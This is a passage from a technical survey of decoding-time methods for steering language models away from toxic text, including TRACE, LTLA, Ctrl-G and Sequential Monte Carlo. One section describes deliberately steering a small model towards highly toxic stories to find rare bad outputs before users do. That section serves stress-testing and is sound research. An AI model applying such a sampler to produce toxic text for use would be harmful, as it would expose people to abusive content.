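SASA worked better on a model with chat training. On the same difficult prompts, it cut the expected maximum toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.727 to 0.234 and its toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. The paper suggests that such a model's representations separate toxic from non-toxic text more clearly. The results for this model don't include perplexity, so the loss in fluency is uncertain.

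### Correcting the reply and adapting to the user

Strong steering can also pull a text away from its subject. In *From Chaos to Cure* (AAAI 2026), Shang, Cheng and colleagues call this semantic drift and argue that guiding each token makes it worse. They also note that a toxic phrase in the prompt tends to influence every later token. Their system instead uses a one-billion-parameter model to correct the reply after the base model has written it.

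To make training examples, they find toxic phrases of one to three tokens in a prompt and have a chat model replace them with milder ones of similar meaning. For example, "dumb little" plus a swear word becomes "silly little fool". The base model then continues the cleaned prompt. The corrector learns to turn the original prompt and reply into the cleaned versions. It trains first on examples that need no change, so it learns to leave good replies as they are.

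On 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Relevance to prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.571 | 0.594 | 0.522 | 33.8 |
| DExperts | 0.311 | 0.261 | 0.413 | 55.7 |
| Corrector | 0.223 | 0.059 | 0.526 | 25.3 |

Relevance measures how similar the prompt and continuation are in meaning. DExperts lowered it by about a fifth, while the corrector left it almost unchanged. In a small timing test, the corrector took 3.1 seconds and DExperts took 5.3.

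Because the corrector needs only text, it also works with commercial models. On GPT-3 (davinci-002), it cut expected maximum toxicity from 0.453 to 0.172. But it avoids the lookahead problem by not trying to sample from the target distribution. The corrected text reflects the corrector's distribution as well as the base model's, which may explain why its perplexity is lower than that of the base model's text. Part of the reduction in perplexity comes from a stricter sampler that drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the top choice. Without that sampler, perplexity was 27.6.

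*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) also does not edit the next-token probabilities directly. It adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the numerical form in which the prompt enters the model, and observes how the output changes. The method does not need logits, but it would not work with a service that accepts only text.

All the guides above apply one standard of toxicity to everyone, although readers disagree about what is toxic. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, gives each user a separate sensitivity setting for each of six kinds of toxicity and uses classifiers to steer an unchanged model accordingly. Three versions of the method reduced the error relative to users' preferences by 15–21%, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the unsteered model's. The reductions tended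 to fall on the kinds of toxicity that each user minded most. The median similarity between the pattern of reductions and the user's settings was 0.845, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the error remained, so this is better evidence that a guide can follow a user's priorities than that it can meet a particular threshold.

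## Can the chance of a toxic ending be computed exactly?

Nobody can compute the lookahead probability exactly for a transformer, but for some much simpler models a program can sum over every continuation in a fraction of a second. Weng and colleagues' steering method, TRACE, therefore trains a simple model to imitate the base model and uses the simple model's exact probability in place of the base model's. Guides such as FUDGE's classifier have to learn the probability from labelled examples, and each new attribute needs a new guide. TRACE trains the simple model once and then needs only a small classifier for each attribute.

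### The two simplified models

The imitation is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which produces text by moving among a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it picks a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then picks a token, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The token at position $t$ is $x_t$, and the state that produced it is $z_t$. The first state has its own starting probabilities, $p(z_1)$. The probability of an $n$-token text together with a particular sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of all these picks.

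A hidden Markov model (HMM) writes far worse than a transformer, but the text it generates next depends on the earlier text only through its current hidden state. A program can therefore sum over the possible continuations from each state and reuse those sums for every prefix.

Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large and fitted an HMM with 4,096 states to them. On one graphics card, sampling took about 18 hours and fitting took about 2. Building the HMM requires only text from the base model, but steering with it requires access to that model's probabilities.

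The classifier has to be simple too, because an arbitrary neural classifier would need to score every continuation separately. TRACE uses a factorised classifier, which gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together:

$$s(x) = \prod_i w(x_i)$$

If "idiot" has a weight of 0.1 and every other word has a weight of 1, any text with one "idiot" in it gets a non-toxic score of 0.1, whatever the context.

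To find the weights, Weng and colleagues generated continuations of RealToxicityPrompts training prompts with GPT-2 Large and scored them with Perspective. They then minimised the squared difference between the logarithm of each non-toxic score and the logarithm of the classifier's prediction. The logarithms penalise mistakes on toxic text more heavily. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.59 if the true non-toxic score is 0.1, but only 0.35 if it is 0.9. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, would be the same in both cases.

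They also sharpened Perspective's scores before fitting, by multiplying the log-odds of each non-toxic score by 10 and adding 3. This turns a score of 0.6 into 0.999, 0.4 into 0.26 and 0.2 into 0.00002. TRACE's target is therefore close to the strict one, with a cutoff near 0.43, rather than the soft one that Perspective's own scores define.

### The forward and backward recursions

TRACE needs to know which state the HMM is probably in after the prefix, and how well texts tend to turn out from each state. A forward recursion answers the first question. It starts from $p(z_1)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1)$ and updates after every token:

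$$p(z_t, x_{\le t}) = p(x_t \mid z_t) \sum_{z_{t-1}} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\; p(z_{t-1}, x_{\le t-1})$$

Dividing by the total over all states gives $p(z_t \mid x_{\le t})$, the probability of each state given the prefix.

A backward recursion answers the second question. Let $b_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position $t$, if the HMM is in state $z$ at that position. At the end of the text no tokens remain, so $b_n(z) = 1$. Earlier values follow from later ones:

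$$b_t(z_t) = \sum_{z_{t+1}} p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)\; \bar w(z_{t+1})\; b_{t+1}(z_{t+1}), \qquad \bar w(z) = \sum_x p(x \mid z)\, w(x)$$

Here $\bar w(z)$ is the average weight of the tokens that state $z$ produces. None of these values depend on the prefix, so the program computes them once, before generating any text, and stores $n \times h$ numbers, where $h$ is the number of states.

The lookahead probability of a prefix combines the two results with the weights of the tokens already written:

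$$a(x_{\le t}) \approx \Big(\prod_{i \le t} w(x_i)\Big) \sum_{z_t} p(z_t \mid x_{\le t})\; b_t(z_t)$$

All candidates for the next token share the same earlier tokens, so the earlier tokens' weights cancel when the program rescales the probabilities. This leaves the base model's probability for each candidate, multiplied by the candidate's own weight and by the sum over states.

Each generated token takes on the order of $h^2 + hV$ operations, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The $h^2$ part moves the state probabilities forward one step, and the $hV$ part updates them for every candidate token at once. With $h = 4{,}096$ states and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the first part takes roughly 17 million multiplications and the second roughly 206 million.

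### A two-state example

Suppose an HMM has two states, calm and hostile, and stays in its current state with probability 0.8. Harsh tokens have a weight of 0.1 and all others a weight of 1. The calm state produces harsh tokens 10% of the time, so its average weight is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91$. The hostile state produces them 60% of the time, so its average weight is 0.46.

With one token left after the current one, the backward recursion gives

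$$b(\text{calm}) = 0.8 \times 0.91 + 0.2 \times 0.46 = 0.82$$
$$b(\text{hostile}) = 0.2 \times 0.91 + 0.8 \times 0.46 = 0.55$$

With two tokens left, it reuses these results:

$$b(\text{calm}) = 0.8 \times 0.91 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.46 \times 0.55 = 0.648$$
$$b(\text{hostile}) = 0.2 \times 0.91 \times 0.82 + 0.8 \times 0.46 \times 0.55 = 0.352$$

Suppose the base model has written "My boss is" and must choose between "always" and "such", with two more tokens to follow. Neither word is harsh, so both have a weight of 1. The calm and hostile states are equally likely before this choice. The calm state produces "always" nine times as often as the hostile state does, so choosing "always" would raise the probability of the calm state to 0.9. The hostile state produces "such" four times as often as the calm state does, so choosing "such" would lower that probability to 0.2.

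| Candidate | Base probability | Probability of calm state | Lookahead probability | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.618 | 0.247 | 0.501 |
| such | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.411 | 0.246 | 0.499 |

The lookahead probability for "always" is $0.9 \times 0.648 + 0.1 \times 0.352 = 0.618$. Under the base model, the odds of "such" over "always" were 3 to 2, and after steering the two words are about equally likely. The token weights alone would not have changed these odds, because both words are harmless.

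### What is exact and what is not

The recursions give the exact expected score over all continuations if the HMM generates the continuations and the token weights define the score. Neither condition holds for real text. In his lecture slides, Van den Broeck calls the HMM a "tractable digital twin" of the language model. He describes the substitution as "abusing Bayes rule" because the two factors in the rule come from different models.

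Because of this mismatch, TRACE only partly avoids the compounding errors that affect FUDGE. The errors would cancel if the HMM also chose the tokens, but TRACE draws its tokens from the base model, so a small error can remain at every step where the two models differ.

Weng and colleagues also offer an optional adjustment that applies the same kind of sharpening to the lookahead probability at each step. It multiplies the log-odds by a number, which they varied from 1 to 1.8. In the example, a multiplier of 1.8 would raise the probability of "always" from 0.50 to 0.58. Like GeDi's large exponent, this strengthens control, but it deliberately gives up exactness because the result is no longer an expected score.

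### What TRACE's own tests found

Weng and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and Gemma 2B, a newer Google model, on 1,000. They generated 25 continuations per prompt, scored their toxicity with Perspective and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL. They took most of their figures for competing methods from earlier papers, so the comparisons with their own unsteered runs are more reliable than those with other methods.

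| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| With TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 |
| With TRACE and sharpened lookahead | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.75 |
| With TRACE, HMM from 1 million samples | 0.195 | 0.03 | 16.78 |
| With TRACE, HMM from 10 million samples | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.68 |

With TRACE, the share of GPT-2 Large prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from about one in four to one in 60. The continuations remained varied. Their entropy was 52.5 with TRACE and 52.1 without it, and the share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.87, or fell to 0.85 with sharpening. GPT-4o mini rated sets of Gemma continuations on a scale from 1 to 5. The non-toxicity rating rose from 4.39 to 4.69, while the fluency rating fell from 3.76 to 3.72.

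In the preprint, steering took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation. Weng and colleagues give an overhead of 20% in their abstract in the conference proceedings. Both figures are well below the doubling or tripling that the paper lists for GeDi and DExperts.

Weng and colleagues conclude from the two Gemma runs that a better HMM improves steering, but the evidence is thin. On 1,000 prompts, a toxicity probability of 0.03 instead of 0.02 is a difference of about ten prompts, which could be chance, and the HMM trained on less data had the better perplexity. The result does suggest that a tenth of the samples may give most of the benefit, which would matter to anyone sampling from a larger, slower model.

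Once the HMM is in place, fitting a classifier for another attribute takes about ten seconds on tens of thousands of examples. Weng and colleagues also fitted classifiers for 76 fictional and historical characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor, in about three seconds each from some 300 question-and-answer pairs per character. They judged the imitations with the same classifiers that had steered the text, so the high scores mainly show that the steering worked as intended and are weaker evidence that a reader would recognise the characters.

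The method can also combine attributes. If two factorised classifiers are independent given the text, multiplying their weights token by token gives a factorised classifier for both attributes together, and the recursions apply unchanged. The test steered GPT-2 Large towards text that was both political and non-toxic, using 7,500 prompts.

| Steering | Toxicity probability | Political relevance | Perplexity |
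|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.257 | 0.169 | 25.74 |
| Non-toxic | 0.026 | 0.168 | 27.33 |
| Political | 0.244 | 0.333 | 29.32 |
| Both | 0.027 | 0.344 | 29.71 |
| Both, with sharpened political lookahead | 0.024 | 0.516 | 32.78 |

Each classifier changed its own attribute and barely affected the other. This required no training examples that were both political and polite, which is an advantage when such examples are rare.

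A product of token weights is well suited to scoring the absence of something, since one bad token can spoil the whole text. Weng and colleagues therefore trained the political classifier to recognise non-political text. Steering towards politics then requires one minus that score, which is not a product of token weights. The exact expected score for "non-toxic and political" is still easy to compute, as the expected non-toxic score minus the expected score for "non-toxic and non-political". But in the last row of the table, only the political estimate is sharpened, which implies that the experiment multiplied two separate lookahead probabilities. Multiplying them is exact only if the two attributes are independent across continuations.

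### Why such a crude classifier can steer

The factorised classifier fits Perspective's scores poorly. Its cross-entropy for toxicity was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. A loss as low as 0.007 is possible only if nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, so these losses mean roughly that the neural classifier typically gave the right verdict a probability of 99%, and the factorised one 68%. If 13% of the texts were toxic, a program that ignored the text and always predicted 13% would also have scored 0.386. The paper doesn't give the toxic share, so it is unclear how much better the factorised classifier was than a program of this kind.

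The fit is poor partly because a token's weight ignores context, so "damn" counts the same in "a damn good game" as in a threat. A hostile sentence made of ordinary words gets no extra penalty. Longer texts also score lower even when they are harmless. If ordinary tokens have an average weight of 0.99, a harmless text of 20 tokens scores 0.82 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.13.

However, steering is less demanding than classification. At each step TRACE only has to rank the candidates for the next token, and any error that affects all of them equally disappears when the program rescales the probabilities. The base model keeps the text fluent and on topic, so the weights don't have to account for grammar or meaning.

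The HMM makes up for some of what the classifier misses. The classifier can't detect that "My boss is such" is likely to continue with something toxic, but the HMM has learned which words tend to precede harsh ones, so those earlier words are penalized too. The classifier's weights only need to mark some words that are common in toxic text. A hostile sentence that would have contained one of those words then becomes less likely from its first few tokens. Weng and colleagues take their results as a sign that an exact sum with a simple classifier can match or beat a rough estimate with a better one.

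The test may also have been easy for this kind of method. Perspective supplied the scores for both training and evaluation, and Gehman and colleagues had warned that toxicity classifiers rely too much on swear words and slurs. If the scores depend mainly on particular words, a classifier made of word weights can do well on the test without making the text much less hostile to a reader.

Weng and colleagues don't report a run with the same token weights but no HMM. Such a run would help separate these explanations by showing how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead. It would amount to adding a fixed bias to each token's logit, as some commercial interfaces allow.

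### Letting the base model read the prefix

The HMM's other weakness is that it makes poor use of context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely as the next word, but an HMM trained on GPT-2 Large's output gave almost the same predictions for both sentences. The lookahead probability for toxicity may therefore hardly respond to the part of the prefix that matters most.

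Their method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), has the base model read the prefix and leaves only the future to the HMM:

$$q(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{z_t} q_{\text{enc}}(z_t \mid x_{\le t})\; q(x_{>t} \mid z_t)$$

The first factor, which replaces the forward recursion, comes from a single linear layer that turns the base model's internal state (1,280 numbers for GPT-2 Large) into probabilities for the 4,096 hidden states. The second factor is an ordinary HMM, so the backward recursion still works. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained the layer and the HMM together on 10 million generated texts. They cut each text at a random point and adjusted both to raise the probability of the actual continuation.

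Two design choices keep this fast. First, the head runs once per step, on the current prefix, and one step of the HMM's forward recursion then accounts for each candidate token. Otherwise the base model would have to process the prefix again with each of 50,000 candidates added. Second, the HMM's own parameters stay the same for every prefix. A network that produced a new HMM at each step could be more accurate, but the program would have to repeat the backward recursion every time.

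The neural head requires more access than TRACE does, because it reads the model's internal state. A user who sees only probabilities can't use it.

LTLA predicts continuations better than a standard HMM, with perplexity 10–15% lower across different numbers of states and 60% lower for the very next token. The effect on toxicity was small. On GPT-2 Large, expected maximum toxicity was 0.152 with LTLA and 0.163 with TRACE using sharpened lookahead, at the same perplexity. Toxicity probability was 0.015 and 0.016, a difference of about ten prompts in 10,000. Even this small gain may not come from the neural head, because LTLA was trained on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts training prompts, while TRACE's HMM was trained on text GPT-2 generated without a prompt. Decoding with LTLA took 1.14 times as long as with the base model alone.

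One likely reason for the small gain is that both methods use the same kind of factorised classifier. A better forecast of the coming words can't help with insults that the token weights don't capture. There was also little measured toxicity left to remove.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested continuations of 1,000 tokens. The program looked only 128 tokens ahead at each point, so it steered by the near future rather than by how the whole text would end. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity barely changed (13.74 and 13.65). This is encouraging, since most tests stop at 20 tokens. But a single insult may have little effect on Perspective's score for a passage of several hundred words.

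The neural head also allows steering with inputs that an HMM can't process, such as images. The researchers tested this by having Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters, caption images from the Hateful Memes dataset. The highest toxicity among 25 captions averaged 0.249 without steering, 0.224 when the prompt asked the model to avoid toxic language, and 0.188 with LTLA (the paper labels its toxicity measures inconsistently, but these values fit its description). The steered runs seem to have used the same prompt, so the fair comparison is between 0.224 and 0.188. Perplexity rose from 2.46 to 3.56, a larger relative increase than in the text experiments.

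### How much a hidden state can carry

However good the neural head is, everything the HMM uses from the prefix has to pass through one hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove a limit on how much that can be:

$$I(x_{\le t};\, x_{>t}) \le H(z_t) \le \log_2 h$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the prefix and the continuation, which is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. The continuation depends on the prefix only through the state, so it can't share more information with the prefix than the state does. That amount is at most the state's entropy $H(z_t)$, which is largest when all $h$ states are equally likely.

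With 4,096 states, the limit is 12 bits. Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary can take 15.6 bits, so the state can't always record even the last word, let alone who is speaking to whom. Doubling the number of states raises the limit by only one bit and quadruples the size of the table of transition probabilities. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tried structured tables that need fewer parameters, which let them use up to 152,100 states, or about 17 bits, for the captioning model. In their tests on text, though, an HMM with 16,384 states and such tables was not clearly better than an ordinary one with 1,024 states, which takes about the same amount of computation.

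The limit may be less of a problem for toxicity than it sounds, because whether a text ends up toxic is a yes-or-no question whose answer contains at most one bit. Twelve bits would be ample if the HMM's states were trained to answer that question. But they are trained to predict words in general, which lets the same HMM work for any attribute without retraining but probably uses most of the capacity for grammar and topic.

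### Hard constraints with Ctrl-G

TRACE grew out of Ctrl-G, a method for rules that a text either satisfies or breaks, such as word bans. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) introduced Ctrl-G in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. A token weight of zero bans a token, but token weights can't ban "catatonic" while allowing "cat", because the classifier has no memory of the previous token. Ctrl-G adds that memory with a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a text one token at a time and moves between a fixed set of states along labelled edges.

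Three states are enough for this ban. The automaton starts in state A and moves to B whenever it reads "cat". From B, "atonic" leads to C, another "cat" keeps it in B, and anything else takes it back to A. The automaton never leaves C, and it accepts the text if it ends in A or B.

The backward recursion now runs over pairs of states, one from the HMM and one from the automaton. Let $g_t(z, s)$ be the probability that the automaton will accept the finished text if, after $t$ tokens, the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton is in state $s$. At the end of the text, this is 1 if $s$ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow from later ones:

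$$g_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\; g_{t+1}(z', s_x)$$

$s_x$ is the state that the automaton moves to from $s$ when it reads token $x$. All tokens on the same edge lead to the same state, so the program can add up their probabilities in advance. For an automaton with $m$ edges, the calculation then takes on the order of $nmh^2$ operations. The automaton that bans "catatonic" has six edges, so for a 20-token text and 4,096 hidden states, the calculation takes about 2 billion multiplications, done once before generation starts.

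Unlike TRACE, Ctrl-G guarantees that the text satisfies its rule. If a token makes the rule impossible to satisfy, its lookahead probability is exactly zero, however badly the HMM approximates the base model. The HMM's errors affect only the proportions among permitted texts. In the referee example, a ban on the insult should give "a pro" a probability of 0.286, but masking gives it 0.5. If an HMM estimated the chance of avoiding the insult after "a" as 0.5 instead of the true 0.4, "a pro" would have a probability of 0.333, much closer to the correct value than masking gets.

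For Ctrl-G, Zhang and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter model with an HMM of 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. They tested it on adding to stories while using given phrases and keeping to a given length. Ctrl-G satisfied every constraint, while GPT-4, given only written instructions, had a success rate of 57% when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap. Human raters scored GPT-4 higher for the quality of its continuations (4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.08) but Ctrl-G higher for filling gaps (3.67, compared with 3.44). Zhang and colleagues suggest banning offensive words as a future use but didn't test it, so there is no direct comparison with Gen-C or masking on toxicity.

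Later work extends this approach to more kinds of rules. Some patterns require very large deterministic automata. For example, detecting a group's name exactly ten tokens before an insult takes about 1,000 states, because the automaton has to track which of the last ten tokens were group names. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once, needs only about a dozen. But several paths may accept the same text, and counting each text only once is a #P-complete problem. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) estimates the HMM's sum for such automata by sampling, with a provable limit on the error and polynomial running time. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) shows how to compute the sum exactly for nested formats such as JSON, which is more useful for program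 code than for detoxification.

None of these extensions removes the error that comes from the HMM itself, but *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* describes a way to correct it. The program multiplies the HMM by the automaton to get a larger HMM that can generate only permitted texts. It uses this larger HMM to guide several drafts in parallel, weights each draft by how far the guided probabilities differ from the base model's, and copies or drops drafts based on their weights. The distribution of the drafts approaches the true target as their number grows. In tests on function calls, keyword sentences and database queries, it got close with far fewer drafts than when the program used masking as the guide.

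## How can a neural toxicity classifier guide unfinished text?

TRACE can compute the lookahead sum exactly only because it replaces the toxicity classifier with a product of word weights. Two other approaches keep a full neural classifier and estimate the sum from a few sampled texts. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) writes several texts in parallel, copying the most promising and dropping the least promising. SConE (2025) drafts an ending for each candidate token and uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how similar endings would score.

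### Sequential Monte Carlo

The partial texts in SMC are called particles. To compare them, a program needs a twist function $\psi$, which estimates the lookahead probability of a prefix. It then repeats three steps until every particle is finished:

1. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution. The simplest proposal is the base model itself.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the change in its estimated prospects.
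3. Draw a new set of particles at random from the old one, with probability proportional to weight, and make the weights equal again. This is resampling. Particles with high weights tend to get several copies, and particles with low weights tend to disappear.

When the base model proposes the tokens, the weight update is

$$w_t = \frac{\psi(x_{\le t})}{\psi(x_{<t})}$$

With any other proposal $q$, the program also multiplies the weight by $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})/q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. At the last token, the classifier's score $s(x)$ replaces $\psi$ in the numerator.

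Multiplying the updates along a whole text gives $s(x)/\psi(\text{prompt})$, because the intermediate estimates cancel. The twist function therefore determines which drafts get more computation, while the classifier determines how much each one counts in the end. With enough particles, the output approaches the target distribution even if the twist function is poor, a safeguard that guide models such as FUDGE's don't have.

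Suppose four particles start from "The referee was", where the lookahead probability is 0.695, and the base model extends two with "fair" and two with "a". With a perfect twist function, the first round goes like this:

| Particle | New token | New lookahead probability | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fair | 0.98 | 1.41 | 35.3% |
| 2 | fair | 0.98 | 1.41 | 35.3% |
| 3 | a | 0.41 | 0.59 | 14.7% |
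| 4 | a | 0.41 | 0.59 | 14.7% |

The two "fair" particles have 70.5% of the weight, the same share as in the target. Resampling most often gives three copies of "fair" and one of "a". In the next round, each "fair" becomes "fair today" with a weight of 1. If the base model continues "a" with "pro", that particle's weight is 0.95/0.41, or 2.32. If it continues with the insult, the weight is 0.05/0.41, or 0.12, and the program then returns the insult 3.9% of the time.

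Averaged over all the random draws, this four-particle sampler returns the insult 4.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% in the target distribution. Importance resampling with four finished drafts returned it only 3.8% of the time. Resampling midway adds noise, which outweighs its benefit for a two-token text. It can be worthwhile for longer texts, where the program would otherwise spend most of its time finishing drafts that went wrong early.

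A better proposal uses the twist function to choose the tokens as well, with $q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\psi(x_{\le t})$. The weight update becomes

$$w_t = \frac{\sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\psi(x_{\le t})}{\psi(x_{<t})}$$

If $\psi$ is the true lookahead probability, every weight is 1. The numerator equals the denominator because a prefix's lookahead probability is the average of the lookahead probabilities after each possible next token. In the referee example, this average is $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.41 = 0.695$. The proposal is then the next-token rule itself, and each particle is a sample from the target, so one would be enough.

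FUDGE uses the same proposal with an imperfect estimate and no weights, so its errors compound. SMC corrects FUDGE's error at each step by using the inverse of that error as the weight.

### Checking prefixes without a learned twist

A twist function can be written by hand instead of trained. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, steered Llama models with hand-written rules. In one example, no word could have more than five letters. Token masking continued "The Fed says" with fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which could not become whole words without breaking the rule. SMC can use the same mask as its proposal and weight each particle by the total probability of its permitted tokens, so a particle that reaches a dead end loses most of its weight.

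Ordinary resampling often keeps several copies of the same particle. To avoid this, Lew and colleagues extend several copies of each particle independently, then choose among the results without replacement. Their program also stores the model's computations for shared beginnings, so it processes each beginning only once. They say the method takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps several high-probability texts in parallel.

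Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, added checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing an unfinished program to see whether it crashes. The sampler runs these checks only on the particles it has already extended, and can wait for the end of a line or statement. With ten particles, the method improved results on all four tasks:

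| Task | Base model | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal in formal language | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | 0.132 | 0.577 |
| Writing data-science code | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Writing database queries | 0.531 | 0.620 |

Scores measure accuracy, except for the molecules, where they measure drug-likeness. On three of the tasks, SMC with a tenth as many particles matched or beat a version that weighted only finished texts. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

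None of these tasks involved toxicity. A neural toxicity classifier could be one of the slow checks, but it would score only the words already written. It would therefore barely lower the weight of "The referee was a" before the insult appeared. The sampler could still save time on long replies by dropping a particle soon after its first insult. To avoid the opening that leads to the insult, it needs a twist function that predicts the ending.

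### Learning a twist function

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a neural network for this. Their contrastive twist learning compares two sets of prefixes, one cut from texts in the target distribution and one that the current twist function favours. The gradient for each text length $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\nabla \log \psi(x_{\le t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\big[\nabla \log \psi(x_{\le t})\big]$$

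The first average is over prefixes of target texts, and the second is over prefixes distributed in proportion to $p(x_{\le t})\,\psi(x_{\le t})$. Training raises the estimates for the first set and lowers them for the second. Once the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and training stops.

This procedure minimises the KL divergence from the target to the twisted distribution. This divergence heavily penalises a twist function that gives almost no probability to a prefix that can end well. Zhao and colleagues hope this will stop the sampler from dropping good prefixes too early.

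Training the twist function requires samples from the target distribution. Rejection sampling provides exact samples if acceptable texts are common enough. Otherwise, the program runs SMC with the current twist function and weights the finished texts by their true classifier scores.

The toxicity experiment steered towards toxic text, because such a sampler can be used to find rare bad outputs before users do. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and every story began "Once upon a time, there was a". The target included only stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one such story.

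Weighting complete stories sampled from the base model usually found none that qualified. Adding a learned twist function and resampling, with the base model still proposing the tokens, came close to the target but took many particles. Using the twist function to choose the tokens came close with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Adding resampling to this learned proposal made no clear difference, so most of the gain came from the proposal itself.

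On a softer target, defined by the classifier's probability, contrastive learning beat three other ways to train the twist function. The KL divergences between the resulting proposal and the target were 1.11 and 1.07 in the two directions, compared with 3.24 and 2.00 for FUDGE's training method.

These results don't show how well twisted SMC removes toxicity from a modern model. On ordinary prompts, most drafts are already acceptable. Twist learning would therefore have plenty of examples, but rejection sampling would also take little compute. Detoxification resembles the story experiment only on prompts where nearly every draft is toxic.

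### Measuring how close the sampler gets

Zhao and colleagues also show how to check a sampler against its target without listing all possible texts. If the program resamples at every step, multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of $Z$, the probability that a draft is acceptable:

$$\hat Z = \prod_t \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^{(k)}$$

where $K$ is the number of particles. On average $\hat Z$ equals $Z$, but the average of its logarithm is never above $\log Z$, because random variation lowers an average logarithm. This gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, the program plants one exact sample from the target among the particles, guarantees that it survives every resampling, and averages $\log \hat Z$ over such runs.

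The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's output and the target. A small gap therefore proves that the sampler is accurate.

With one particle and the base model as proposal, the sampler is the base model, and the estimate is the classifier's score for one draft. In the referee example, the average logarithm of this estimate is −0.919 over the base model's texts and −0.093 over the target's. These averages are lower and upper bounds on the true value, $\ln 0.695 = -0.364$. The gap between them, 0.826, equals the sum of the two divergences in this case. With a perfect twist-based proposal, both bounds equal −0.364.

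The check needs an exact sample from the target distribution, which may be hard to get for the prompts where steering matters most. It also relies on the classifier's definition of toxicity, so a sampler could pass and still produce text that readers find offensive.

### Weight collapse and lost variety

SMC often fails because a few particles end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_k w_k)^2 / \sum_k w_k^2$. It equals the number of particles if the weights are equal, and falls to about 1 if one particle has nearly all the weight. In the referee round, it is 3.4 with 4 particles. Many programs resample only when it falls below half the number of particles, so they would skip resampling in that round and carry the unequal weights forward.

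Small errors in the twist function can add up over a long text until a few particles hold nearly all the weight. Suppose the errors change the logarithm of each particle's weight by a random amount at every token, with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a large set of particles, the effective sample size would be about 17% of the total after 20 tokens and 0.01% after 100.

Resampling makes the weights equal again, but copies of the same particle share the same text so far. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, show that the effective sample size doesn't reflect this loss of diversity. If 16 different particles have equal weights, one round of ordinary resampling leaves descendants of only 10.3 of them on average, while the effective sample size stays at 16. In the referee round, there is a 25% chance that all four new particles are "fair", after which the sampler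 can't produce "a pro".

This can also distort a toxicity test. RealToxicityPrompts measures the most toxic of 25 continuations. If all 25 come from one SMC run, many may share an opening, and the worst of 25 near-copies will tend to look less toxic than the worst of 25 independent texts. A fair test needs a separate run for each continuation.

Ahmadi and colleagues replace ordinary resampling with an older method called Chopthin. It splits particles with very high weights into copies that share the weight, leaves those with middling weights unchanged, and randomly removes some of those with low weights. The resulting particles still have unequal weights, but the largest weight is at most 5.8 times the smallest, which keeps the effective sample size to at least half the number of particles. In the referee round, Chopthin would return all four particles unchanged.

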